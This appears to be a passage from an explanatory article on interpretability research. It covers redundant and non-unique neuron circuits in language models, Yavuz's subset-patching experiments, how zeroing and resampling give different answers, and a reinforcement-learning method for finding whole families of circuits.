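Either circuit can therefore do the task alone, but this does not prove that the full model uses both. Setting more than 96% of the connections to zero puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and the search may have found connections that work together only in that state. Also, the circuits only had to rank two names correctly, not make the right name the most likely next word.

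Another result suggests that the circuits are not independent within the full model. When Chen and colleagues removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, although 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. Either the 96 shared connections are important, or other parts of the model interfere with the second circuit.

Earlier research had shown that some of GPT-2's attention heads, components that move information between words, do little in normal use but take over when researchers disable the heads that usually supply the name. Suppose the main head adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and a backup head adds 2, but only when the main head is disabled. Disabling the main head then lowers the score by only 1, although it normally contributes 3. Disabling both lowers the score by 3, even though the backup normally contributes nothing.

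Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits differ from such backups because the redundancy is part of the model's normal operation. But their test of each circuit also disables the rest of the model, so it cannot rule out that some connections matter only when other parts are disabled.

### All 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons

Another way to show that neurons matter is to disable a group of them and see whether the model's answer changes. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives an example using a riddle about *The Lion King*. Yavuz (2026) recounts in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* that removing 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B changed its answer from Scar to Simba. The probability of "Scar" was 0.24 without these neurons and 0.91 when 18 random neurons were removed instead.

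The example shows that the group matters, but not how many of its neurons are necessary or whether different neurons could have the same effect. Yavuz investigated this with groups of 12 neurons in three smaller models, using two-step questions. For example, answering "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?" requires identifying Simba and then Scar.

Yavuz recorded the neurons' activations while the model answered only the first step, identifying the main character. Yavuz then copied these activations into the same neurons during the full question, a technique called patching. This often made the model score Simba higher than Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons with large measured or estimated effects and tested all 2^12 = 4,096 subsets.

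| Model | Answers changed by the full group | Smallest subset that changed the answer | Questions with non-overlapping subsets that each changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Intervening on twelve random neurons never changed an answer. Intervening on the full group changed the answer to 28 questions, but the full group was rarely necessary. For 17 of those questions, intervening on either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough to change the answer.

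Changing one of these subsets can change the answer, whereas holding a sufficient subset fixed preserves it. In the min model at (1,1), changing either reading changes the output, so {x1} and {x2} are both subsets of the first kind, but preserving the output requires fixing both readings. Two groups of neurons that can each change an answer may therefore both be necessary for the original answer, and need not be substitutes for each other.

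Non-overlapping subsets were more common when the model only slightly preferred the right answer. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a small preference, or margin, but only 4 of the 13 with a larger one. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, but the pattern is unsurprising. If every neuron pushes towards Simba and the effects add up, two separate subsets can each change the answer only if the full group's effect is more than twice the margin. The median effect was 1.5 times the margin in Qwen, 1.9 in Llama and 1.8 in Gemma. In practice, the neurons' combined effect was usually smaller than the sum of their separate effects, so separate subsets could each change the answer even when the full group's effect was below twice the margin.

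Whether a group looks unique therefore depends on the model's confidence and on which neurons the researcher considers. Where Yavuz found no separate subsets among the 12 neurons, there could be others elsewhere in the model. The results are also preliminary because the models are small and Yavuz used at most 11 questions for each. Yavuz also identified the separate subsets from the scores of the two names, without checking the text the model would generate.

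### When zeroing and resampling disagree

The conclusion can also depend on what replaces the original activations. In another experiment, Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B to choose a country's capital from two options, and selected 12 neurons for their effect when set to zero. Zeroing all 12 lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But resampling the 12 neurons, which means giving them the activations they had on other capital questions, also had almost no effect.

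The activations of these neurons were nearly the same for every question. Their typical size was 2.53, and they typically differed by only 0.12 between questions, so setting them to zero changed them by about 20 times the usual variation. The neurons seem to supply a steady signal that the calculation needs. If so, removing the signal would break the calculation, but swapping the neurons' activations between questions would not change the answers.

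Zeroing correctly showed that the model needed the signal, but resampling gave no evidence that the signal carried information about a particular capital. A researcher who used only zeroing could easily have called these neurons a "capital city" circuit. Only the content-matched control revealed the problem, because the neurons passed the other usual checks. Their effects added up almost perfectly and carried over to rephrased and new questions.

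The same control gave a more mixed result for the two-step questions. Patching the neurons with activations from an unrelated two-step question typically removed 85% to 92% of the margin, so much of the effect came from disrupting the right answer and did not require information about Simba. However, patching from the first-step question usually had a larger effect, enough to change the answer. The selected neurons also had little effect when Yavuz patched them in other two-step questions, so they were not simply a general signal like the one in the capitals experiment.

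### Searching for the whole family of circuits

If a model has several minimal circuits, researchers can try to find them all, as TIE* does with gene signatures. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (Tsui, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trains a program to propose many subsets at once. The method assumes that if a subset is sufficient, so is every larger set that contains it. Each successful proposal covers the larger sets that contain it, and earns a reward for those that no other proposal in the batch covers. This reward favours subsets that are minimal, because removing an unnecessary part makes a proposal cover more sets, and different from each other, because copying another proposal earns nothing.

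On logic problems with 14 variables and an average of 18 minimal solutions, the method found 67% of the solutions, compared with 24% for the best of the other learning methods.

Tsui and colleagues then divided Qwen3-1.7B into 476 components and looked for circuits that answer exam questions. To test a circuit, they replaced every component outside it with that component's activation on another prompt. The circuit passed if this changed the model's output probabilities by less than 20% as much as replacing all the components did. For three exam subjects, they found 14, 10 and 8 circuits. The 14 circuits for the first subject used 189 components between them, but only 7 appeared in all 14. For the other two subjects, 15 of 230 components and 10 of 136 appeared in every circuit.

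These families may be incomplete, and their members may not be strictly minimal. The assumption that a working circuit still works when components are added sometimes fails in real networks. Tsui and colleagues checked that removing any one component made a circuit fail the test, but removing several together might still leave a circuit that passes.

The circuits also worked less well on new questions. They averaged 0.38 across ten subjects, on a scale where 1 means a circuit behaves like the full model and 0 means it is no better than replacing every component. To pass on the original prompts, a circuit had to score above 0.8. Some of the differences between circuits may therefore reflect the prompts used to find them, much as gene signatures vary with the patients sampled.

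Whether the existence of several circuits matters depends on the researcher's goal. Méloux and colleagues point out that, for practical purposes, an explanation may only need to help predict or control the model. Someone who wants to change a particular answer needs only one group of neurons that works. But a researcher who wants to make sure that a model can no longer do something has to deal with every circuit that could do it, because another may still work after one is disabled.

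Some leading research teams have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Anthropic's team now focuses more on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The reasons include the need to investigate misbehaviour by current models and concern that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had described a similar change at Google DeepMind. These reasons are mainly practical and do not show that a complete explanation is impossible.

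Cammarata is more optimistic and argues that researchers can now understand most neurons even in very large models. In a vision model with an improved design, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. But researchers who knew what each neuron responds to would still have to test neurons together to learn which combinations are enough for a particular answer.
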